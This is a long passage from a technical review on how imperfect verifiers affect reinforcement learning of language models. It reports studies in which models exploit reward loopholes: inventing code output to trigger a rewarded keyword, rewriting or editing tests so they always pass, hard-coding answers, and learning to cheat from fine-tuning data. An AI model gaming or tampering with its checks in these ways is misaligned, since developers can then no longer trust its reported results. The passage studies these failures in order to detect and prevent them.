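Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured this tolerance by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP, rewarding each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of 16 responses. The average reward late in training, measured with the correct tests, was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed and 0.870 with 30%. It fell to 0.806 at 40% and to 0.355 at 50%, which is below the untrained model's 0.487. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% noise allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

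Reversing a whole group is mild noise for GRPO. It turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ for any $p$ below one half. Errors on individual responses can instead change the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues measured a best reward of 0.900 without noise. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed single responses and 0.854 when they reversed single test results. They ran the single-response and single-test settings only twice each, but a developer whose verifier makes independent errors on separate responses should still expect training to tolerate less noise than it did in the main experiment.

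In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a fraction of mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82% accuracy on the MATH-500 test, and reversing 40% of the rewards lowered its final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model did not learn.

Other models tolerated fewer errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drifting, and they left out GRPO's usual cap on how far one update can shift a response's probability. Restoring the cap in a short test raised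 performance with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the training method explains part of the loss. A positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn well in the time available.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a best reward of 0.871 on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its reward on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the results the smaller one accepted were less likely to be correct. The researchers did one run per judge and did not identify what the model had exploited. Random noise with a positive $J$ should not make the judge's scores rise while real performance falls.

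### Planting systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. The task was arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate endless new problems and compute every answer, so the researchers could train on the faulty verifier while measuring the true reward of every response. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems, with four responses to each. They chose a difficulty at which both models started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with the perfect verifier.

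They planted one kind of error at a time:

- **Random errors.** The verifier accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones.
- **Rejected formats.** It rejected correct answers if the response contained a common marker for displayed formulas or, in another run, if it lacked one.
- **A rejected language.** It rejected every response in English.
- **A loose tolerance.** It accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the correct value.
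- **A keyword.** It accepted any response that contained a chosen word, such as "python" or "Certainly".

The researchers distinguish four outcomes by what happens to the true reward. In **ideal** training it rises as it would under a perfect verifier. In **delayed** training it rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a **plateau** it rises and then stops well short of that level. In a **collapse** it falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The final accuracies on 500 new problems show how little these outcomes depended on the rate of error alone:

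| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects responses with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
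| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo under random rejections was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped, so "delay" understates the effect. But random errors caused much smaller losses than the keywords did. The same pattern appeared in runs with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Systematic rejections usually did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the ban on English, the verifier at first rejected almost every correct answer, but Qwen learned to respond in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo got around the ban by inserting repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. But a model can't avoid rejection if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, so it gets no signal to learn from there.

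The plateaus arose because nearly every response started to pass. Under the loose tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. When all four responses to a problem pass, their advantages are zero, so training no longer pushed the model to turn close answers into exact ones. In the "Certainly" case, the model added the word to the start of otherwise ordinary reasoning. Its answers were often right, but it earned the reward whether they were or not. Qwen could still solve most of the problems. Given 16 attempts, it solved 90.0% of them at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect verifier.

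The "python" runs collapsed because the models learned not only to use the word but also to write Python-like code and invent its output, without doing the calculation. In one example, the response gave −33.0534 when the correct answer was 79.637. The verifier rewarded this way of answering, which replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

### Why the starting error rates mislead

A systematic error's rate changes as the model learns to trigger or avoid the error, so a rate measured on the untrained model's responses can become useless within a few dozen steps. The English ban initially produced a false-negative rate close to 100%, which puts $J$ near zero, yet it only delayed learning. The run with the "python" loophole collapsed even though its initial false-positive rate was low and $J$ was near 1.

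Measuring $J$ continuously would explain the plateaus, but not the collapse. At a plateau the verifier accepts both correct and wrong work, so $J$ has fallen to zero and learning stops, as Rad and colleagues predict. Their theory predicts a collapse only when $J$ is below zero, which can't happen with a keyword verifier because it never rejects a correct answer. The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass, whereas with the "python" loophole some always pass and others never do.

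Another part of the same theory suggests how the collapse could happen. Rad and colleagues also consider a model with several correct ways to solve a problem, all earning the same reward. In their analysis, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest. A verifier with a keyword loophole gives the same reward to a wrong response containing the keyword as to a correct one. If the model produces such wrong responses more easily than correct ones, they can crowd out the correct ones even though both earn the same reward.

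Removing some of a verifier's errors can also make training worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers a verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. Final accuracy was lower than with the original verifier, especially for OLMo. Errors on one side of the correct answer can train the model to overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides have no consistent direction.

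### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

To find out which keywords are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They sampled responses from the untrained model, computed each response's advantage using the perfect verifier, and averaged over the responses that contained the trigger:

$$C = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*_1$ to $A^*_n$ are the advantages that a perfect verifier would give them. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their group, and a negative value means that they are correct less often.

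They then chose 51 three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four of the runs illustrate the results:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
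| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and it faded from the model's responses before training could reinforce it. The two phrases with positive values occur naturally in correct calculations. The model used them more and kept doing arithmetic, but it stopped improving once nearly all its responses passed.

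Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product is about −0.017 for "reason step by", −0.008 for "let me verify", +0.011 for "add the first" and +0.033 for "to the result". These values don't rank the four runs by harm, since "let me verify" did the least harm but has the second-lowest product. They are more useful as a rough classification, in which a clearly negative product suggests a collapse, a slightly negative one little effect, and a positive one a plateau.

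A developer can estimate both quantities before training by sampling the model's responses, checking carefully which are correct, and listing features that might fool the verifier. The estimates apply only to the model that produced the sample. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", so that loophole had no effect. But the "Certainly" loophole made its performance level off much lower than that of the base models. Most of the loose tolerances made it collapse, probably because it could already produce answers that were nearly right.

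The effect of a trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's true reward fell at first and then recovered. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger, and training was nearly ideal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but by the definition above, that quantity depends on the perfect verifier, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that correct answers still passed every time, so they earned more reward than the trigger once the model could produce them often enough. This doesn't explain why the models didn't learn to use the trigger at the start, when they solved only about a fifth of the problems.

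Errors can also interact in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" loophole with the ban on English, which took precedence when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed, though it had only plateaued with the loophole alone.

### Adding a perfect verifier to some steps

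Developers sometimes have a more accurate check that is too expensive to use on every response. Egashira and colleagues simulated this situation by replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

In most of these runs, the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. Once the faulty verifier accepted every answer, it provided no training signal, so the steps with the perfect verifier could improve the models' arithmetic. A collapsing run is harder to rescue because the faulty verifier first trains the model to abandon the reasoning that the perfect verifier would reward. If a developer can run an accurate check only occasionally,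 that may therefore be enough against a trigger that can accompany correct work, but not against one that replaces it.

### Seven ways to degrade an exact verifier

Keywords planted in an arithmetic checker are artificial, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) degrades a verifier in ways closer to the shortcuts that developers take. The model's task is to explain why a security policy allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision. The true reward is high if the model cites those features and no others.

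Before training, the researchers measured each degraded verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier while the exact one scored every response. The model's true reward on new policies was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final rewards for the same verifier, they come from two runs:

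| What the verifier does | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores explanations exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the model cites the relevant features, ignoring extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
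| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. At the end of one run, the verifier that checked for sufficient features gave the model a reward of 0.940 on new policies, while the true reward was 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every response got the decision right, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

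Random misreadings reduced the true reward without producing a trick. The 15% error rate applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of responses had at least one misread feature, and the rate isn't directly comparable to those in the results on random noise. The last three verifiers in the table did little or no measurable harm. The one with a missing rule often scored explanations too low, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order, and GRPO-style training mostly uses the ranking.

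Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact verifier:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. A developer can measure $s$ without any training and estimate $u$ from a short pilot run. The factor $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which on average score explanations above their true value, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier that ranks explanations wrongly can teach the model a bad habit, while a pessimistic one mainly fails to reward good explanations.

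The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and training settings, and with a second model. Training on the sufficient-features verifier lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 originally, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. Optimistic verifiers again caused a larger loss for a given selection error, though the estimate was too uncertain to confirm how much larger. The formula is therefore better for ranking verifiers than for predicting the size of a loss.

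The audit succeeded because Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test material, so it already covered the behaviour that training later produced. Egashira and colleagues found that initial error rates can't predict a collapse, but they measured those rates on what the untrained model wrote. A similar audit of the arithmetic verifier would have missed the "python" loophole unless someone had thought to include that word.

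### What the wider evidence supports

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mainly delay learning. False positives that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger, including many in real test suites, tend to lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

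This distinction resolves some apparent contradictions. A post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) discusses earlier work in which training on supposedly "100% incorrect" answer keys reduced performance by only 5%. Many of those answers turned out to be right. When the keys really were wrong, the loss exceeded 9%. The wrong keys in this research, by Zhu and Kang, came from a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the average loss across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Such errors persist on the same questions and match what the model already tends to get wrong, so little can be inferred about their effect from tolerance of random flips.

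The evidence for the general conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results each come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects between studies but not their size, because the models, training budgets and measures differ too much. Llama collapsed under noise that Qwen tolerated, which is a reason to expect other exceptions.

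Qwen's dominance is a problem because some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so they should produce no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers disagree about the cause. A side effect of the cap on updates may amplify a useful habit that the model already had, such as reasoning in code. The model may also have seen the test during pre-training, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to gains in strong models outside the Qwen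 family. A Qwen model's high score after training with a faulty verifier therefore doesn't prove that it learned from the correct part of the reward.

Several of the noise experiments partially check whether the reward caused the improvement, because a run with 50% random errors is close to training on random rewards. In that condition, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Python problems, Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn mathematics, and Qwen3 8B ended below its starting level on MBPP. The improvements at lower noise in those studies therefore probably came from the reward. Egashira and colleagues avoided memorised answers by generating new problems, and found the same outcomes in OLMo as in Qwen. A developer testing a verifier can include a similar control by training one copy of the model on coin-flip rewards and crediting the verifier only with improvement beyond that copy's.

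## Checking whether the model can find the loophole

Egashira and colleagues' predictor, conditional advantage, needs a sample of responses that contains the trigger. A rare trigger may not appear in any sample small enough for a developer to check by hand, but it may well appear during training, which samples many more responses.

### What a sample can miss

If a model produces an exploit with probability $p$ in each response, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ responses is

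$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

For an exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses, the formula gives:

| Responses | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

An audit of 1,000 responses would miss this exploit about nine times in ten, but the exploit would almost surely appear in a training run of 100,000 responses. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million responses, it would appear about 530 times.

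If none of the 1,000 responses in an audit contains an exploit, the exploit's rate is probably below 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. But at a rate of 0.3%, a run of 100,000 responses would still contain 300 examples. An audit can also miss an exploit because it covers too few tasks. If the exploit works on only 1% of tasks, an audit that draws 50 responses from each of 20 tasks has an 82% chance of including none of the vulnerable tasks.

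The calculation leaves out whether training reinforces the exploit once it appears. The exploit must outscore other responses in its group, and GRPO reinforces it most when all the others fail. With groups of 16, on a task the model solves 2% of the time, the exploit would be the only passing response in about 74% of the groups where it appeared. On a task the model solves 30% of the time, the figure is below 1%. Ten appearances could therefore establish an exploit on hard tasks but have little effect on easy ones.

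The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant, but every update changes it. If $p$ is zero, training can't reinforce the exploit unless other changes in the model first make it possible.

### What makes an exploit easier to find

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with eight planted judge biases, and the model exploited six. Each bias gave a bonus for one feature, such as a particular word or self-praise. The researchers compared how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For the three biases that the model exploited within 116 steps, the odds of seeing the feature were about the same in both. For the two that took longest, at 460 and 478 steps, the odds were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones.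 Training that improves the responses would make such a feature rarer, which may explain the delay, but the evidence is only a correlation across six runs.

The researchers also asked the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded at least 95% of the time for three kinds of feature but only 66% of the time for a strict output format. When a model discovered the format bias during training, its use of the format grew more slowly than its use of the other exploits. A developer can test a suspected loophole the same way, by asking the model to trigger it. Success shows that the model can exploit the loophole, but not that it would try to without being asked.

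Training settings also affect how soon hacking becomes common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a planted loophole, and noted the point at which at least half of a run's responses were hacks. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach that point. Runs reached it sooner when more responses were sampled per problem, as the calculation above suggests. They also reached it sooner when they started with the easy problems, possibly because this left the hard ones, where correct responses are rare, until later.

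Whether and when a run finds a loophole also depends heavily on chance. Deng and colleagues repeated the same training recipe ten times and split the runs into two sets of five. The median onset differed between the sets by 24% on average. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose loophole caused 5 of 10 runs to collapse, although the runs differed only in their random seed. One clean pilot run is therefore weak evidence that a model won't find a loophole.

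Some models fail to learn exploits even when researchers want them to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning in this environment produced less hacking than the researchers expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another.

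### Zhang's experiment with leaky tests

The best evidence against alarm comes from Zhang, who tested how errors in a real test suite affect training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP exercises under two rewards. The leaky reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the hardened reward replaced them with the extra tests from EvalPlus, about 105 per task. Each reward had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks, seeds and settings. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other small models.

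Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. This audit of 4,000 programs predicted well on which tasks training would reward false positives. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

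| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The audit worked less well on hard tasks. On three tasks, one for each model, it found no leak, yet more than half of the programs rewarded in training were false positives. The untrained models had passed the original tests in only one to four of 16 attempts at each of these tasks, so the audit had few passing programs to examine. The programs written during training also revealed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had cleared. These misses matter because on hard tasks a wrong program is more likely to be the only one in its group that passes.

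Training on the leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points but had little effect on ability. On 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the hardened reward scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on the leaky tests. The 90% confidence interval for the difference was −0.42 to 0.74 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

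Zhang examined all 2,821 programs counted as false positives in the main model's runs and estimated that 47.6% were truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs, required a particular convention or run out of time. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the estimate fell from 68.8% as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program.

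In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only incorrect programs. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of the rewarded programs, but their share stayed at about 15%.

Zhang then checked whether the errors predated training. For 11 recurring errors, Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept the wrong ones that passed the original tests. In 9 of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. The tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and there was no sign that the models learned new ones.

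To test whether exploitation needed more training, Zhang ran new 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models. False positives again did not grow as a share of rewarded programs. This is good evidence for the DeepSeek model but weaker evidence for Llama, because the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more often than not.

### How far Zhang's result extends

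The models improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points during training. The data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.75 points from the leaky tests, or between a quarter and a half of that improvement. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of ability, but the leak could still have kept the models from learning a fair part of what they otherwise would have.

The runs were also small, so a model had few chances to find a rare exploit. Zhang's totals imply about 6,400 responses per run, or roughly 26 for each task, and the model returned to each task only about three times. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses would have turned up in just under half of the runs, usually only once.

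In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the model earned full reward if its program passed the examples printed in the prompt. At first, most of the wrong programs that passed were ordinary failed attempts, and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer. But over runs of roughly 100,000 responses, the hard-coded programs became dominant. These runs were longer than Zhang's, but the prompt also differed, encouraging hard-coding by asking for "the most minimalist" code that would pass the examples.

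Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 to 800 steps and short exercises. The problem may be worse on long tasks. Zhang cites research on coding agents that found the gap between passing the checks and doing the work correctly grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. The models also had no known way to tamper with the tests, so the result doesn't apply to a harness that a model can edit.

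### An exploit inherited from training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a harness of that kind. The task is to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model returns two files, one with the problem and its solution and the other with the test. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test so it always passes. A separate check against the original problem gives the true reward, which the researchers did not use in training.

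They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, using up to 160,000 responses per run. Only two learned to hack. The other six improved at the arithmetic, even though changing one line of the test would have earned full reward every time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning, as many developers do. They used 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. The models' hacking rates were close to zero after fine-tuning, so a small audit at that stage would have found little. But two of the six models that had resisted, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%. Their true reward fell as they abandoned correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned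 on the same examples, hardly hacked at all.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This is strong evidence that the examples caused the hacking. Filtering out examples that failed the test couldn't have removed them, because they passed.

The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that cheated. With 100 cheating examples (5%), Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time. It had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheating examples mixed with far more honest ones.

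The data may also influence which exploit a model uses. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### An exploit that fails, then returns

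Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write access to the function that tested their programs. They did this to imitate a permissions mistake, but never told the models to use this access. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests.

From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the tests. These early attempts mostly failed because the new tests still checked the answers, and the models' own programs could not pass them. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models did this less often and tried to solve the problems instead, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Each model followed this sequence with all five random seeds.

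After 200 steps, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time when it had write access, and Llama 78.9%. Without that access, Phi solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained on a protected harness. A developer who checked the run at step 20 would have seen hacking decline and might have concluded that training had corrected it.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because they earned so little reward honestly. When they tested this with easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. In a second test, they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking, which fits GRPO's advantage formula.

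The origin of the successful exploit is less clear. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models more about what would pass. A simpler possibility is that a few early rewrites already used print statements, and training reinforced them because they worked.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors, ran into the same problem without planting an exploit. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation when it couldn't write a correct version of its own. The copies were probably the only responses that earned any reward, so training strongly reinforced them. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but it hacked too, more subtly, by optimising the simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones unchanged.

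### Three routes to an exploit

These experiments suggest three ways a model can come to exploit a verifier. The exploit may already be present in the untrained model's ordinary mistakes, as in Zhang's experiment. The model may learn it from examples or documents in earlier training, as in Countdown-Code. Or the model may discover it during reinforcement learning, as the two models that hacked without fine-tuning in Countdown-Code appear to have done.

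A developer can look for whether a model already had an exploit or discovered it during reinforcement learning by sampling the same tasks from the original model, the fine-tuned model and checkpoints during reinforcement learning. The answer depends partly on sample size, because an exploit that looks new may have been present all along at a rate too low to detect. A low hacking rate can also rise later in training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used a probe to score how far models had internalised a flawed reward. Among checkpoints that still hacked rarely, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest.

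**Exploits already present.** If false positives are mostly accidental, a more capable model should produce fewer of them on the same tasks. But developers tend to give better models harder tasks, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to tell false positives from correct programs. It scored 0.89 on the small model's programs and 0.62 on its own, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two sets of programs differed in other ways, so capability alone may not explain the drop. Still, an audit that relies on a language model to spot wrong programs may become less reliable as the trained model improves.

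**Inherited exploits.** Predicting whether a model will use an inherited exploit depends more on its training data than on its capability. A more capable model can imitate a wider range of exploits, and it can pass them on when developers use its output to train other models. In Countdown-Code, the worst hacking after fine-tuning on o4-mini's examples was in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that size matters, because Llama-3.1-8B resisted and the researchers trained all the parameters of the smaller models but only a small set of added parameters in the larger ones. In Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with invented reward-model biases, the model exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests that a capable model may not need examples.

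**Discovered exploits.** A model that can solve its tasks already earns plenty of reward honestly, so it has less to gain from an exploit, as Phi's results on easier problems show. But a more capable model can also write exploits that a weaker one would never produce, as the 32-billion-parameter model in *Kevin* did. It may not need many training steps to find them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. The models often needed several games to discover the hack, but they were much more likely to use it again once they had used it.

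The balance between these effects depends on how hard the tasks are for the model being trained. If developers keep raising the difficulty as models improve, the models will still rarely earn reward honestly, while the range of possible exploits grows. Frontier models would then be more likely to discover exploits than the small-model experiments suggest, and their developers have already reported exploitation in training. Developers should therefore repeat the audit whenever the model or the task set changes, and concentrate on tasks the model rarely solves.

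## Checking whether one loophole pays on many tasks

The effect of a loophole also depends on how many tasks have it. In a run of 10,400 steps, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, an exploit that a model produces once in 10,000 responses would appear about 530 times. If it works on every task, it can earn reward each time. But if the training set has 10,000 tasks and the exploit works on only one, the model gets that task about 33 times during the run and has about a 5% chance of ever trying the exploit on it.

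After its first success, an exploit that works on every task can earn reward again in the next batch. If it works on only one task, more than 300 steps pass on average before that task comes up again, and updates from other tasks may undo what the model learned.

### Flaws in one task and flaws in many

A missing test case usually helps a model on only one task, while a flaw in a shared harness or in Lean's software can help it on every task. The kind of check can also create a loophole in every task that uses it, even if the harness works as designed and every test is right. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes probing verifiers for errors before training begins, gives two examples for programming tasks. One verifier runs only the tests the model can see, and another accepts printed output as evidence that a program is correct.

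A loophole may work on many tasks but need a different response for each, so resubmitting an identical response on other tasks can miss it. To better estimate how widely the loophole works, a developer can describe the method to a language model, ask it to apply the method to a random sample of other tasks, and count how many of the wrong responses pass.

### What ideal training does to accepted errors

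Li and colleagues start their analysis of reuse with an idealised case. If training found the exact best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, the probability of response $y$ to task $x$ would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy's probability, $r$ is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. All accepted responses to a task get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

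Suppose a model's responses to a problem are correct 30% of the time, wrong but accepted 10% of the time, and rejected 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.43, training makes accepted responses about 10 times more likely relative to rejected ones, and the three shares become 65%, 22% and 13%. The model now passes far more often, but a quarter of its accepted responses are still wrong, the same fraction as before training. In this ideal case, the model inherits its errors from the reference copy, and training doesn't favour them over correct answers.

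Li and colleagues define the hack fraction as the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They compute it for each task and then average over tasks, because pooling all the accepted responses can mislead. Training raises the pass rate most on tasks where it was low, and on those tasks accepted responses are more likely to be wrong. In their setup, the pooled share would rise by 5.7 percentage points even under ideal training. A developer who tracks only the pooled share could mistake this rise for a model learning to exploit the verifier.

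### How other tasks push a wrong answer up or down

Real training takes many small steps and never reaches the exact optimum. A language model also uses the same parameters for every task, so an update from one task changes its responses to others.

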